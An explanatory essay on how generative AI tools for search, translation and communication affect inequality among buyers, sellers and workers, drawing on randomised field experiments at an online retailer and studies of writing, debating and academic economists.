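# Who gains when AI makes searching, translating and communicating easier

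## Frictions, platforms and unequal gains

In economics, a friction is anything that hinders a trade two parties both want, such as the time, effort or money it takes, or a misunderstanding between them. Online marketplaces removed many frictions by showing goods and prices from all over the world on one screen. Generative AI, software that writes, translates and answers questions in ordinary language, is now reducing others, mostly those that come from foreign languages and the effort of explaining oneself. Novices gain most from it in some settings, and people who were already doing well gain most in others. Economists have only recently begun to measure these differences.

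A shopper in Poland with a broken jacket zip might type *zamek 60 cm* into a cross-border shopping site. In Polish, *zamek* can mean a zip, a lock or a castle. The site stores its product information in English, so its software first translates the query word by word, and it returns locks. After some scrolling, the shopper finds a zip of about the right length. The listing has no text, and its four photographs do not show whether the zip comes apart at the bottom, as a jacket zip must. The shopper asks in Polish, but the seller is a small firm in China where nobody reads Polish. The shopper gets an automatic reply and gives up, although the zip was the right one.

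The shopper is invented, but *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacles on a large, unnamed cross-border retail platform with hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small, and buyers in more than 100 countries. Its search engine translated queries into English without accounting for what the shopper meant, and it had long handled some languages badly, including Polish. Nearly half of the products that the platform sold on its own account had little or no written description, because the Chinese vendors behind them usually supply pictures. Shoppers who had a question about those products before buying got a notice that customer service was unavailable.

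*Search friction* is the cost of finding and comparing what is on offer, such as having to scroll past padlocks. *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019), a survey of research on how digital technology changes markets, defines search costs similarly, as the costs of looking for information. *Language friction* is the cost of dealing with someone, or reading a page, in a language one does not know well. *Communication friction* is the cost of asking, answering, explaining or presenting oneself clearly. It also exists between people who share a language, for example when a seller has no time to reply. In practice, one friction can cause another, as when a bad translation led to the Polish shopper's bad search.

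Search queries contain few words, so an error in one key term can ruin a search. *Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) describes this problem in systems that take a question in one language and search documents in another. The risk is greatest when the question is short and contains rare words or words with complicated grammatical forms. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OneQuery*, give an example from AliExpress, the Chinese company Alibaba's international shopping site. A Spanish speaker looking for a motorcycle exhaust had typed *escape yamaha mt 07*. When the researchers ran the query through a conventional chain of separate programs, the language detector labelled it English because "escape" is a common English word. The query therefore went untranslated, and the last program took "escape" for the name of a product model.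 A single language model that handled the whole query at once got it right, probably because the motorcycle's name pointed to spare parts. General-purpose translation tools don't fully solve the problem either. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) reports shopping-specific errors in over 30% of pairs of queries and products after translation with tools such as Google Translate and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

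AI tools can help at each point where the zip sale failed. A language model can use the length in the search query, 60 cm, to infer that the shopper more likely wants a zip than a castle. It can also write the missing product description. A chatbot can answer the shopper's questions in Polish, or software can translate between the shopper and a human agent who writes in English. Fang and colleagues studied versions of all these tools. Sellers have AI tools too. Morton (2026) reports in *eBay Winter 2026 Seller Check-In* that, at its winter 2026 briefing for sellers, eBay expanded its AI tools for creating listings in bulk.

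### Who is on a platform, and how the operator earns

A platform market is an online marketplace whose operator sets the rules and designs how buyers are matched with sellers, or clients with workers. *Search Frictions and the Design of Online Marketplaces* (Fradkin, 2015), which draws on internal data from the accommodation site Airbnb, describes how marketplaces use records of user behavior to build their search and matching algorithms. An operator that adds AI to its search engine therefore changes what every seller's customers see, whether or not the sellers know about the tool.

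On a shopping site, the groups that matter most for inequality are new and experienced buyers, and small and large sellers. Fang and colleagues counted buyers as inexperienced if they fell below the median in recent spending, recent days logged in, or years since registering, and made a separate comparison for each measure. They counted sellers as new if they had been on the platform for less than five years. They measured a seller's size by annual sales and by number of sub-accounts, since a shop with one or two is typically a family business. All these measures cover only one site, so a "new" buyer may be well off and an experienced shopper elsewhere. A finding that new buyers gain more therefore does not show whether poorer people gain more than richer ones.

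The frictions on hiring platforms, where clients are the buyers and workers are the sellers, were known before generative AI. Goldfarb and Tucker cite research by Agrawal, Lacetera and Lyons, who found that platforms with standardised information about workers disproportionately help workers from developing countries. A distant employer who cannot judge an unfamiliar school or firm can still read a test score. Goldfarb and Tucker also cite a study by Lyons in which international teams could be less productive because their members had trouble communicating. A worker whom employers can find through a platform can therefore still have trouble communicating on the job.

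The platform operator has its own interests. It usually takes a cut of each sale and charges sellers for advertising, and it may also sell goods itself. eBay (2025) reported revenue of $2.82 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Goods worth $20.1 billion were sold on its marketplaces that quarter (Morton, 2025, *eBay Q3 2025 Earnings*), so eBay's revenue was about 14 cents per dollar of goods, including 2.6 cents from advertising. Amazon's advertising revenue for the same quarter was $17.7 billion, which covers everything from sellers' sponsored listings to video (TheWrap, *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3*). Outside sellers accounted for 62% of the units sold through Amazon (EcommerceBytes, 2025, *Amazon Grew North American Sales 11% in 3rd Quarter 2025*), and Amazon sold the rest itself, in competition with them.

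An operator that charges commission earns more from any extra sale, whichever seller makes it, but advertising income depends on sellers wanting more visibility than ordinary search results give them. An operator may therefore welcome a tool that turns more visits into purchases and be less keen on one that makes every small seller easy to find for free. Goldfarb and Tucker describe a related pattern in the early years of online retail, when prices fell but still differed widely between sellers of the same product. Economists had expected easier search to push those sellers towards one price. The differences remained partly because firms influence how hard it is to compare prices. Some sellers, for instance, hid the shipping fee until the last page.

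### How an experiment measures a gain

If an operator switches on a chatbot in November and sales rise in December, that is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, since sales rise before Christmas anyway. Comparing shoppers who chose to use the chatbot with those who ignored it is hardly more reliable, because people who ask questions may already be closer to buying.

A *randomised field experiment* avoids both problems. Researchers randomly assign real customers on the real site either to get the tool (the treatment group) or to carry on as before (the control group). With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded. Any difference in what they then do, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the tool and is called the *treatment effect*.

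These experiments often measure total spending or the *conversion rate*, the share of shoppers who buy at least once in the period studied. In September and October 2023, the retailer in Fang and colleagues' study ran an experiment with 44,614 shoppers who had a question before buying. About a third, the control group, got the usual notice that no service was available, and the rest got an AI chatbot. Roughly 6.0% of the control group bought something, compared with 7.3% of the chatbot group. The chatbot therefore raised the conversion rate by 1.3 percentage points, a 21.7% increase over the control group's rate.

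A treatment effect depends on what the treatment is compared with. When the researchers compared the same chatbot with human agents instead of with no answer at all, they detected no difference in conversion or sales. Both results are correct. The comparison with no answer applies to sellers who had nobody answering questions, and Fang and colleagues point out that many small sellers on the platform are in that position because they cannot afford live support in several languages. Much of what looks like a difference between tools, or between the people who use them, may be a difference in what those people had before.

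### What "unequal" can mean

The statement that new buyers gained more than experienced ones can mean at least two things. New buyers may have had the larger *absolute gain*, in dollars or percentage points, or the larger *relative gain*, as a percentage of where they started. When one group starts well ahead of the other, the group with the larger absolute gain can have the smaller relative gain.

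Whether the gap between the groups has changed depends on how one measures it. The difference between experienced and new buyers' conversion rates shrinks only if new buyers have the larger absolute gain, while the ratio of experienced to new buyers' rates shrinks whenever new buyers have the larger relative gain. A single result can therefore narrow the gap by one measure and widen it by the other, so two people can honestly report opposite conclusions from it.

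Columbia Business School, where two of Fang's co-authors teach, says in its summary of the research that the chatbot raised conversion by 26% among inexperienced shoppers and by about 20% among veterans. These are relative gains, so veterans had the larger absolute gain if they were more than 1.3 times as likely to buy without the chatbot. Most of the differences between buyer groups in the experiment are also small enough that chance could have produced them, so these two figures are weak evidence about which group gained more.

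What counts as a gain also depends on the group. An extra sale is income for a seller, before costs, and a contract is income for a worker, but an extra purchase is a gain for a buyer only if the thing was worth buying. AI-written text can raise sales by giving shoppers information they need or by sounding good, and Fang and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They found that return rates and customer ratings got no worse, which makes it less likely that the tools led people to make purchases they regretted, though some disappointed buyers don't return cheap items.

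### Three questions that people run together

People who disagree about whether AI makes a market more equal are often answering different questions: who gets the tool, who gains from using it, and who is better off once the market has adjusted.

The operator of a platform can decide alone who gets access to a tool. The retailer in Fang and colleagues' study tested its description writer only on goods it sold itself, so small outside sellers with bare listings got nothing from that experiment. In other cases, the operator offers a tool and people choose whether to use it. Who benefits then depends heavily on *take-up*, the share of those offered a tool who use it. Even a tool that helps every user equally will widen the gap between large and small sellers if mainly the large ones use it.

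Experiments are good at measuring *heterogeneous effects*, treatment effects that differ between groups of people, provided the groups are large enough. Fang and colleagues had millions of shoppers in some of their experiments, and found that newer, less active and lower-spending buyers gained more. Their evidence for sellers is much weaker. The estimates often suggest larger gains for small and new sellers, but most of the differences are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Columbia Business School nonetheless states without qualification in its summary that smaller and newer sellers "saw larger gains", and describes AI as a "market equalizer".

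The experiments did not address *equilibrium effects*, which are what happens after everyone has the tool and prices, rankings and rivals have adjusted. If one zip seller has a clear description in Polish, that seller takes sales from the others. Once they all have one, the advantage is gone, and the lasting gain may go to shoppers, who can now tell the zips apart. Fang and colleagues estimate that their experiments reached less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers at the time. The experiments ran for between a day and two months, and prices stayed fixed throughout. Some of the extra sales may have been purchases that people would otherwise have made later.

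Earlier research suggests that the market, once it adjusts, will look different from the experiment. Easier search can help shoppers discover obscure products, but it can also lead them all to the same best-seller. Goldfarb and Tucker describe a model by Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat in which both happen at once and products in the middle lose sales. They also cite work by Fleder and Hosanagar on how strongly the outcome depends on the operator's choice of recommendation rule. Recommending whatever other buyers of an item also bought pushes sales towards best-sellers, because nearly everyone has bought those. Niche products get more exposure if the rule instead picks what those buyers bought unusually often, compared with shoppers in general.

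## Why the same tool can narrow a gap or widen it

An AI tool that does part of a job for its users tends to narrow the gap in their performance, because the weakest users did that part worst. A tool that users must direct, check or build on tends to help people more if they are already good at the job. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) observes that machines had both effects long before AI, sometimes evening out differences in physical strength by replacing human effort and sometimes magnifying them.

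A tool can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger users through *gap-filling*, which means that it supplies what weaker users lack and stronger users already have. It can also widen the gap if it is worth more to users who already have skill, judgement or resources, an effect called *complementarity*.

### Two sellers and three formulas

Suppose two sellers write their own product descriptions. The weak seller's bring in 2 orders a week and the strong seller's bring in 8. These numbers stand for each seller's capability, *k*. An AI writing tool then supplies some level of help, *a*.

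Under pure gap-filling, each seller uses the better of their own text and the tool's, so the outcome is the larger of *k* and *a*. If the tool's text would bring either seller 5 orders, the weak seller goes from 2 to 5 and the strong seller stays at 8. If the tool improved enough to bring in 10, both sellers would use it, the gap between them would disappear, and the strong seller's writing skill would lose its value.

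A tool could instead raise everyone's results by the same percentage. The outcome is then *k* × (1 + *a*), where *a* is now the fractional increase. With a 50% increase (*a* = 0.5), the weak seller goes from 2 orders to 3 and the strong seller from 8 to 12, so the strong seller gains four orders and the weak seller only one.

Under complementarity, the percentage gain from the tool rises with the seller's capability. One simple formula is *k* × (1 + *a* × *k*/10). With *a* still at 0.5, the tool adds 10% to the weak seller's orders and 40% to the strong seller's.

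| How the tool works | Weak seller's orders | Strong seller's orders | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Gap-filling (*a* = 5) | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Equal percentage (*a* = 0.5) | 3 | 12 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Complementarity (*a* = 0.5) | 2.2 | 11.2 | 9 | 5.1 |

Gap-filling narrows the gap here whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio, and complementarity widens it on both measures. When everyone gains by the same percentage, the difference grows but the ratio stays the same.

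Real tools mix these effects. An AI writer can fill a gap by fixing a seller's grammar and still be more useful to a seller who knows which measurements shoppers ask about. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models AI that a platform supplies to all its sellers, so either effect can be stronger in its model. Weak users can also end up worse off, as happened in an experiment with AI business advice in Kenya, though none of the three formulas allows for this.

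The formulas imply patterns that researchers can look for. If a tool fills gaps, skill should stop predicting results among the people who use it, and their work should be about as good as what the tool produces alone. If the tool complements skill, skill should predict results better than before. Two experiments from early 2023 found opposite patterns, although both used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

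### Professional writing: the gap shrank

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and learned they could use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated document editor, so both groups had the same interruption. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and higher grades earned larger bonuses.

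People who used ChatGPT finished 11 minutes sooner than the control group, which took 27 minutes on average. Their grades were also 0.45 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the grades spread around their average). The weaker writers' grades improved most. Those with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points on the second, while those with a high grade kept it.

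Noy and Zhang also measured the correlation between the first and second grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. Skill had largely stopped mattering for the second grade in the ChatGPT group, as gap-filling predicts, and some of the remaining correlation may come from the fifth of that group who chose not to use ChatGPT.

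In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing was not associated with better grades. The raw ChatGPT output that graders were given scored as well as the work of the people who had used ChatGPT. The outcome was close to the larger of *k* and *a*, and *a* was higher than most participants' own level.

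The formula leaves out time savings, which were similar for everyone even though the gap in quality narrowed. Strong writers also saved about ten minutes, which is a real gain for a freelancer paid by the piece.

However, an employer may not need a writer whose work is no better than the tool's. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that an experiment that gives workers a tool cannot capture a firm's decision to eliminate their jobs.

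The tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because a short prompt could describe each one completely and none required exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected AI to complement workers' skills more in real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was not useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

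The result also held beyond professional writers. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults with very different levels of education a business problem to solve, with or without AI. The more educated participants led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it, a reduction of about three quarters.

### Debating: a gap opened

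In March and April 2023, a few weeks after Noy and Zhang's experiment, the economist Antonio Roldán-Monés tested ChatGPT on 142 undergraduates in a debating competition. *Management Science* published the study, *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2026), this November. The 2024 working paper describes the design and results in detail.

Students debated one-on-one on policy questions such as rent control. Nobody could use ChatGPT in the first round. Then a random half received 20 minutes of training and could use it to prepare for the later rounds, while the others could use only the ordinary internet. Students had about 15 minutes to prepare for each debate. Each spoke for three minutes, then had two more to answer the opponent and conclude. Three debating experts who didn't know about the experiment scored each recording out of 50.

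*The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates*, the plan in the public trial registry, included a test of whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skill. The working paper reports that it increased inequality. On average, ChatGPT added 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But among students with a merit scholarship, those with ChatGPT averaged 33.8 points and those without it 30.2, a difference of 12%. Among the other students, the averages were 31.0 and 30.5. When students were split by first-round score instead, ChatGPT added about 1.7 points in the top half and made no detectable difference in the bottom half.

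This evidence is much weaker than Noy and Zhang's. Only 21 students held scholarships, and only about nine of those had ChatGPT. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, Roldán-Monés found a difference in how much ChatGPT helped scholarship holders and others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if ChatGPT helped both groups equally. For the split by first-round score, the figure is about 6 in 100.

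The scholarship is also an odd measure of who was ahead, because holders and non-holders both averaged 29.4 points in the first round. ChatGPT seems to have opened a gap between them. But 95% of the holders felt comfortable in the language of the debate, compared with 52% of the rest. The holders' advantage may therefore partly reflect language rather than ability, because a student who reads and speaks easily can absorb more of ChatGPT's material in 15 minutes.

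The judges' scores on separate criteria suggest how ChatGPT helped. Scholarship holders with ChatGPT scored 1.4 to 1.9 points out of 10 higher on each of credibility of evidence, rhetoric, rebuttals and overall strength of argument. The other students improved only in clarity, by a quarter of a point. The sizes of these changes are not very reliable, though, because estimates from so few students depend heavily on the statistical model. The holders' gains and losses on the five criteria add up to 6.6 points, nearly twice the 3.6 points in the main comparison.

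### What the two tasks asked of people

Noy and Zhang's participants could paste ChatGPT's answer into a box and submit it. Roldán-Monés argues that weak performers can catch up because they can copy in this way, and that this stops working when people must respond to someone unpredictable. Debaters were allowed to read their speech from a page or screen, so ChatGPT could in effect write the opening, but it could not write the reply to an argument the student had only just heard. This fits the judges' scores, since a script can provide a clear structure but not a good rebuttal.

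Having more material helps only people who can sort it. GPT-3.5 sometimes invented references, and a debater with several arguments and little time had to decide which ones would survive an opponent's attack.

The explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. The experiments differed in their participants as well as their tasks, since one studied professionals and the other undergraduates. A direct test would give the same people the same tool and randomly vary whether they could copy its answer.

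The dividing line also moves as models improve. Belluzzo and colleagues (2026) entered a language model in debates against people. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than its human opponents on clarity and confidence, and about the same on evidence and persuasiveness. A weak debater who could relay such a model's replies during the debate would be in much the same position as Noy and Zhang's writers. Complementarity in debating may therefore have depended on a model that was mediocre at debating and on rules against using it during the debate.

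Both experiments were also too short to show whether using a tool changes the user's own skill, which the formulas treat as fixed. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) examines that question through a three-month experiment on patent drafting. David Autor, an MIT economist, has since warned that young professionals "need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). If weaker users stop learning because the tool makes up for their lack of skill, a gap that it closes could reopen whenever they have to work without it.

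### Economists: one gap narrowed and another widened

Both forces can also operate within one profession. Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang studied academic economists in *Equalizing or Polarizing?*, a 2026 paper from the University of Michigan. They used publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research (a large American research network), signs of AI-assisted writing in papers, and a survey of 227 economists. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with research assistants and those without, but a larger gap between senior and junior economists.

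Jiang and Wang argue that AI makes research easier to carry out and so raises the value of knowing what to research. AI can clean data and write code for an economist who has no assistant. But a senior economist has years of experience judging which questions are worth asking, and that experience is worth more when each project takes less work.

Junior economists used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents, tools that carry out several steps on their own, so differences in use don't explain the result. The senior economists apparently benefited more despite using AI less. In Jiang and Wang's model, gaps can also narrow at first and widen later if AI gets better at the conceptual side of research.

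Nobody assigned AI to these economists at random, so other changes since 2022 could have affected the groups differently. Jiang and Wang found only weak evidence that AI raised the average output of working papers. They also found that economists without assistants placed a larger share of their papers in leading journals after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But those journals are slow to publish, so some of the papers that appeared after the release must have been finished before it.

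Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared papers by the same economist. Economists thanked 0.55 more research assistants by name in papers that disclosed the use of AI than in their other papers. That is a large difference compared with the average of 0.83 assistants thanked in papers without such a disclosure. It came entirely from papers that disclosed using AI for work such as coding or data analysis, with no difference for papers that disclosed using it only for writing.

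Fourie argues that this finding is compatible with the idea that AI replaces assistants, although the two seem to conflict. AI can do the work of an assistant for an economist who cannot afford one, and it can encourage an economist who has assistants to take on a bigger study. However, disclosing AI use is voluntary, and economists may simply be more careful to report it on their most ambitious projects.

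Other disciplines may not follow the same pattern. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) compared social and behavioural scientists who adopted generative AI with similar ones who did not. Early-career researchers and those from countries where English is not the main language gained most. These results may differ from those for economists partly because AI removed a different obstacle. Help with English benefits researchers who struggle to write it, however senior they are, but does little for those who already write it well.

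Computers also had mixed effects. Bigoni and colleagues cite evidence that they increased inequality between people with different levels of education while reducing it between people with different levels of cognitive ability. A claim that AI "reduces inequality" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the groups being compared. On a shopping site, for example, AI could narrow the gap between new and experienced buyers while widening the gap between small and large sellers.

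### Buyers who would have given up

How much buyers gain from easier search depends a lot on when they stop looking. The economist George Stigler's 1961 paper *The Economics of Information* treats search as something that takes a buyer time and effort. Suppose half of all sellers charge $2 for an item and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking a second lowers the expected best price to $2.25, and asking a third lowers it to about $2.13. Each further question saves less on average than the one before, so a sensible buyer keeps asking only while the expected saving is worth the time and effort.

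The same reasoning applies when the difficulty is finding anything suitable, as with the Polish shopper's zip. Suppose the right zip is worth $8 more to a shopper than its price, and opening and checking a listing takes time and trouble worth $1. An experienced shopper knows the right search terms, so half of the listings they open are suitable. One more look is then worth $4 on average, well above the $1 of effort. This shopper needs two looks on average, and so comes out $6 ahead.

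For a newcomer, only one listing in ten is suitable. Looking at one more listing is worth 80 cents and costs $1, so the newcomer gives up at once and gains nothing.

Now suppose an AI tool halves the effort of each look to 50 cents' worth. The newcomer starts searching, needs ten looks on average, and comes out $3 ahead after $5 worth of effort. The experienced shopper saves $1 worth of effort and comes out $7 ahead instead of $6. The newcomer gains three times as much, and only that gain shows up in the conversion rate, because the experienced shopper would have bought anyway.

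A tool can also improve the listings that a newcomer sees. If it interpreted the search *zamek 60 cm* well enough that half the results were suitable, the newcomer would net $6, the same as the experienced shopper, even at the old cost of $1 a look. This is gap-filling, because the tool supplies the knowledge of where to look. Stigler noted that inexperienced buyers such as tourists pay higher prices on average because they lack accumulated knowledge of the market.

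Cheaper search doesn't always favour the weakest searchers. If the tool cut the cost of a look only from $1 to 90 cents, the newcomer would still give up, while the experienced shopper would save 20 cents. Even at 50 cents a look, a shopper for whom only one listing in twenty is suitable would not search, because each look would be worth only 40 cents. Cheaper search does most for people who were close to the point where searching is worth the cost, and those furthest below it may need a different kind of help.

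### Small sellers, best-sellers and the middle

Easier search also changes which sellers buyers find, and economists have made two opposing predictions about how. One is that sales spread to *tail products*, which sell little compared with the best sellers in their category, because buyers who would otherwise settle for something popular and prominent can find an unusual item that suits them better. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester tested this in 2011 with data from a retailer that sold through both a website and a printed catalogue. Tail products had a larger share of sales on the website, even among products that both channels offered at the same prices.

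Huanxing Yang's 2013 model of the long tail distinguishes the cost of a search from its targeting, which is how reliably it leads buyers to the right category of product. Lower search costs or better targeting can bring niche products into the market, because enough interested buyers then find them to make selling them worthwhile. An AI search engine that understands what a shopper means mainly improves targeting.

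The opposing prediction draws on Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*, which asks why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. Rosen's answer is that several mediocre performances are no substitute for one excellent one, and that technologies such as recording let the best performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Similarly, if every shopper can easily compare all the zips on a site, a seller whose zips are slightly better at the same price can take nearly all the orders, provided it can fill them.

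Easier search can bring more orders to the best seller and to a specialist at the same time, as in the 2012 model by Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat. Suppose 100 people want a zip. Eighty need an ordinary one, which two sellers offer, one slightly better than the other. Twenty need an unusual one that only a specialist sells. When search is hard, buyers can't find the specialist or tell the ordinary sellers apart, so the two ordinary sellers get 50 orders each. When search is easy, the 80 ordinary buyers all choose the better seller, the other 20 find the specialist, and the second ordinary seller gets no orders.

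In the 2012 model, sellers also respond by changing what they offer. A seller with a strong product does best by keeping it attractive to almost everyone. Once buyers can compare easily, a seller with a weaker product can't compete on broad appeal and does better by designing something that a few people will like very much. A study that compares only small sellers with large ones can miss the largest losses, which may fall on mid-sized sellers.

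## Search and product information: experiments at an online retailer

Fang and colleagues studied seven AI tools that a cross-border retailer tested on its customers between September 2023 and June 2024. They released their first results in October 2025 and a revised version in June 2026. For six of the tools, the company randomly chose which shoppers got AI and which got the usual service. For the seventh, which rewrote the titles of Google advertisements, it randomly chose products rather than shoppers. Fewer than 1% of shoppers took part in more than one experiment, so one tool is unlikely to have distorted the estimate for another.

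| Tool | Control group | AI group | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no service was available | A chatbot that answered in any language | 44,614 shoppers, two months | Sales +16.3% (5 to 28) |
| Search query refinement | Basic translation of the query | A query that AI had interpreted and rewritten | 1,849,382 shoppers, nine days per language | Sales +2.9% (0.1 to 5.7) |
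| Product descriptions | The existing description, if any | An AI description above the existing one | 4,772,937 shoppers, one week per language | Sales +2.1% (0.4 to 3.7) |
| Push messages | Messages by staff | AI messages for about 40% of the group | 13,715,528 shoppers, one day | Sales +1.6% (−4.8 to 8.0), not significant |
| Google ad titles | Sellers' own titles | AI rewrites of those titles | 1,244,016 products, 12 days | Sales −4.5% (−12.5 to 3.4), not significant |
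| Chargeback defence | Sellers, then outsourced workers | Sellers, then an AI agent | About 30,000 shoppers, two months | Success rate +15% (company figure) |
| Live chat translation | Agents writing in English | The same agents with AI translation | About 200,000 shoppers, one month | Satisfaction +5.2% (company figure) |

The brackets give 95% ranges, calculated from the study's standard errors. Such ranges contain the true effect in about 95 out of 100 experiments. The range for search barely excludes zero, so the true gain could be much smaller than 2.9%. The ranges for push messages and ad titles include zero, so the table marks those results as not significant.

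For the last two tools, the company did not share its data, and its analysts did not report whether chance could explain the differences. A chargeback is a payment that a bank takes back from a seller after the buyer complains, for instance about a missing parcel. Sellers left more than half of these disputes unanswered. Three to five outsourced workers then responded for them, but they could handle only a few cases carefully and used a template for most. The AI agent gathered the order and tracking records and drafted a defence letter for each case. A higher success rate benefits sellers, but the buyers lose their refunds, and the company's figure does not separate false complaints from fair ones.

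Managers chose the seven uses because they looked feasible, affordable and valuable, so the results probably make AI look better than a random selection of tasks would. Two of the five researchers worked as consultants for the company during the project, and a third was its employee.

### From a Polish query to a purchase

The search experiment covered people shopping in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, three languages the old search engine had handled badly. The control group's queries were still translated word for word into English, which can turn *zamek 60 cm*, Polish for a 60 cm zip, into a search for locks.

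In the treatment group, a language model interpreted the query as a whole, inferred what the shopper probably wanted and wrote a clearer English query. For the invented shopper with the broken jacket, that might be "zipper 60 cm". The platform's search algorithm then retrieved products for the new query. The product pages stayed the same, so any effect had to come from which products appeared in the results.

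Shoppers in both groups saw about 310 products each in their search results over the nine days. Refined queries raised the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by products viewed, by 2.0% from a base of about 3.8%. Total clicks rose by 1.1%. The share of shoppers who bought something rose from roughly 8.8% to 8.9%, a relative increase of 1.2%, or about one extra buyer per thousand shoppers.

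The share of clicks that led to an order did not change detectably. That makes sense, since the product pages had the same text and pictures as before. Fang and colleagues conclude that refinement worked at the search stage by bringing up more suitable products.

Buyers with refined queries also viewed 1.5% fewer products, about 10 fewer out of 700. They may have found what they wanted sooner, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only marginally significant and the two sets of buyers are not strictly comparable. Some buyers in the treatment group would not have bought anything without the tool. If they tend to view few products, they lower the average even if nobody else searches less.

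Sales rose by 2.9%, more than twice the rise in conversion. The rest of the estimated increase comes from buyers spending 1.5% more each, which could easily be due to chance. The same shoppers' purchases outside search did not change significantly, so the extra orders do not seem to have replaced other purchases on the site at the time.

An increase of 1.2% in buyers is small for a tool meant to fix a serious problem, probably because most queries did not need fixing. A word-for-word system handles words with one obvious translation well enough, and refinement can help only with the searches that such a system gets wrong. The average over 1.8 million shoppers combines a few who would otherwise have seen the wrong products, such as padlocks, with many who would have found their product anyway. The average gain might be even smaller for widely used languages such as Spanish or French, which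 the experiment left out.

### What the tools replaced

The same development team built all seven tools, so differences in workmanship are unlikely to explain why the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and the ad titles did not raise them. Fang and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to what AI added to the service customers already had.

The chatbot experiment is the clearest case because the company also ran versions with human agents. The additional groups, of about 15,000 shoppers each, help address the concern that the 16.3% could reflect shoppers leaving because the notice saying no service was available annoyed them. The approximate figures below combine the study's estimates.

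| Who answered the shopper | Share who bought | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0% | $1.69 |
| Human agents | 7.4% | $1.89 |
| AI chatbot | 7.3% | $1.96 |
| AI chatbot, with human agents for unresolved questions | 7.8% | $2.11 |

Most of the increase in buyers occurred whether a human or the chatbot answered. The chatbot's advantage over the notice therefore comes mostly from customers getting an answer and avoiding any annoyance the notice caused. But the comparison between chatbot and human agents is too imprecise to show that they were equally good. The 95% range for the difference in sales runs from about 6% worse to 14% better.

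Shoppers who started with the chatbot and could move on to a person spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though this difference is only marginally significant. If it is real, a seller with customer service staff gains from the chatbot too. On the table's figures, a seller with nobody to answer questions would gain 27 cents per enquiry from a chatbot alone, and a seller with staff would gain 22 cents from having a chatbot take enquiries first. The chatbot would narrow the gap between the two sellers only slightly. This comparison between sellers is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only goods that the platform sold itself.

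The product descriptions followed a similar pattern. The company randomly selected about 45,000 of its own products and had AI write structured text covering their features, benefits and typical uses. Shoppers using English, Spanish, French, Portuguese or Korean saw this text above any existing description. In the English-language part of the experiment, the researchers could separate products by the length of the original description. Sales rose by 6.5% for products with descriptions under 50 words, but by only 0.03% for those with longer ones.

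The contrast is smaller for the number of buyers. The conversion rate rose by 2.4% for products with short descriptions and by 1.6% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most of the gap in sales came from how much buyers spent, which varies a lot from order to order. Products with short descriptions may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as price or type. The result fits gap-filling well, but it is less conclusive than the two sales figures alone suggest.

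The retailer's existing push messages lacked variety because one or two employees spent only several hours a month writing a few dozen of them for hundreds of millions of people. During the experiment, the control group received about 2,000 different messages, while AI produced nearly 2.7 million for the treatment group. Clicks rose by 3.1% and the share of people who bought something by 3.0%. But only about 16 people in 10,000 bought anything in response to a message, and the amounts they spent varied widely, so even 13.7 million shoppers were too few to establish an effect on sales. The estimate also understates the effect of the AI-written messages, because only about 40% of the treatment group received them. If the company chose those people at random, the effect on each of them was two and a half times as large, or about 4%. The analysis covers only the first day, when the messages were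 still new to everyone.

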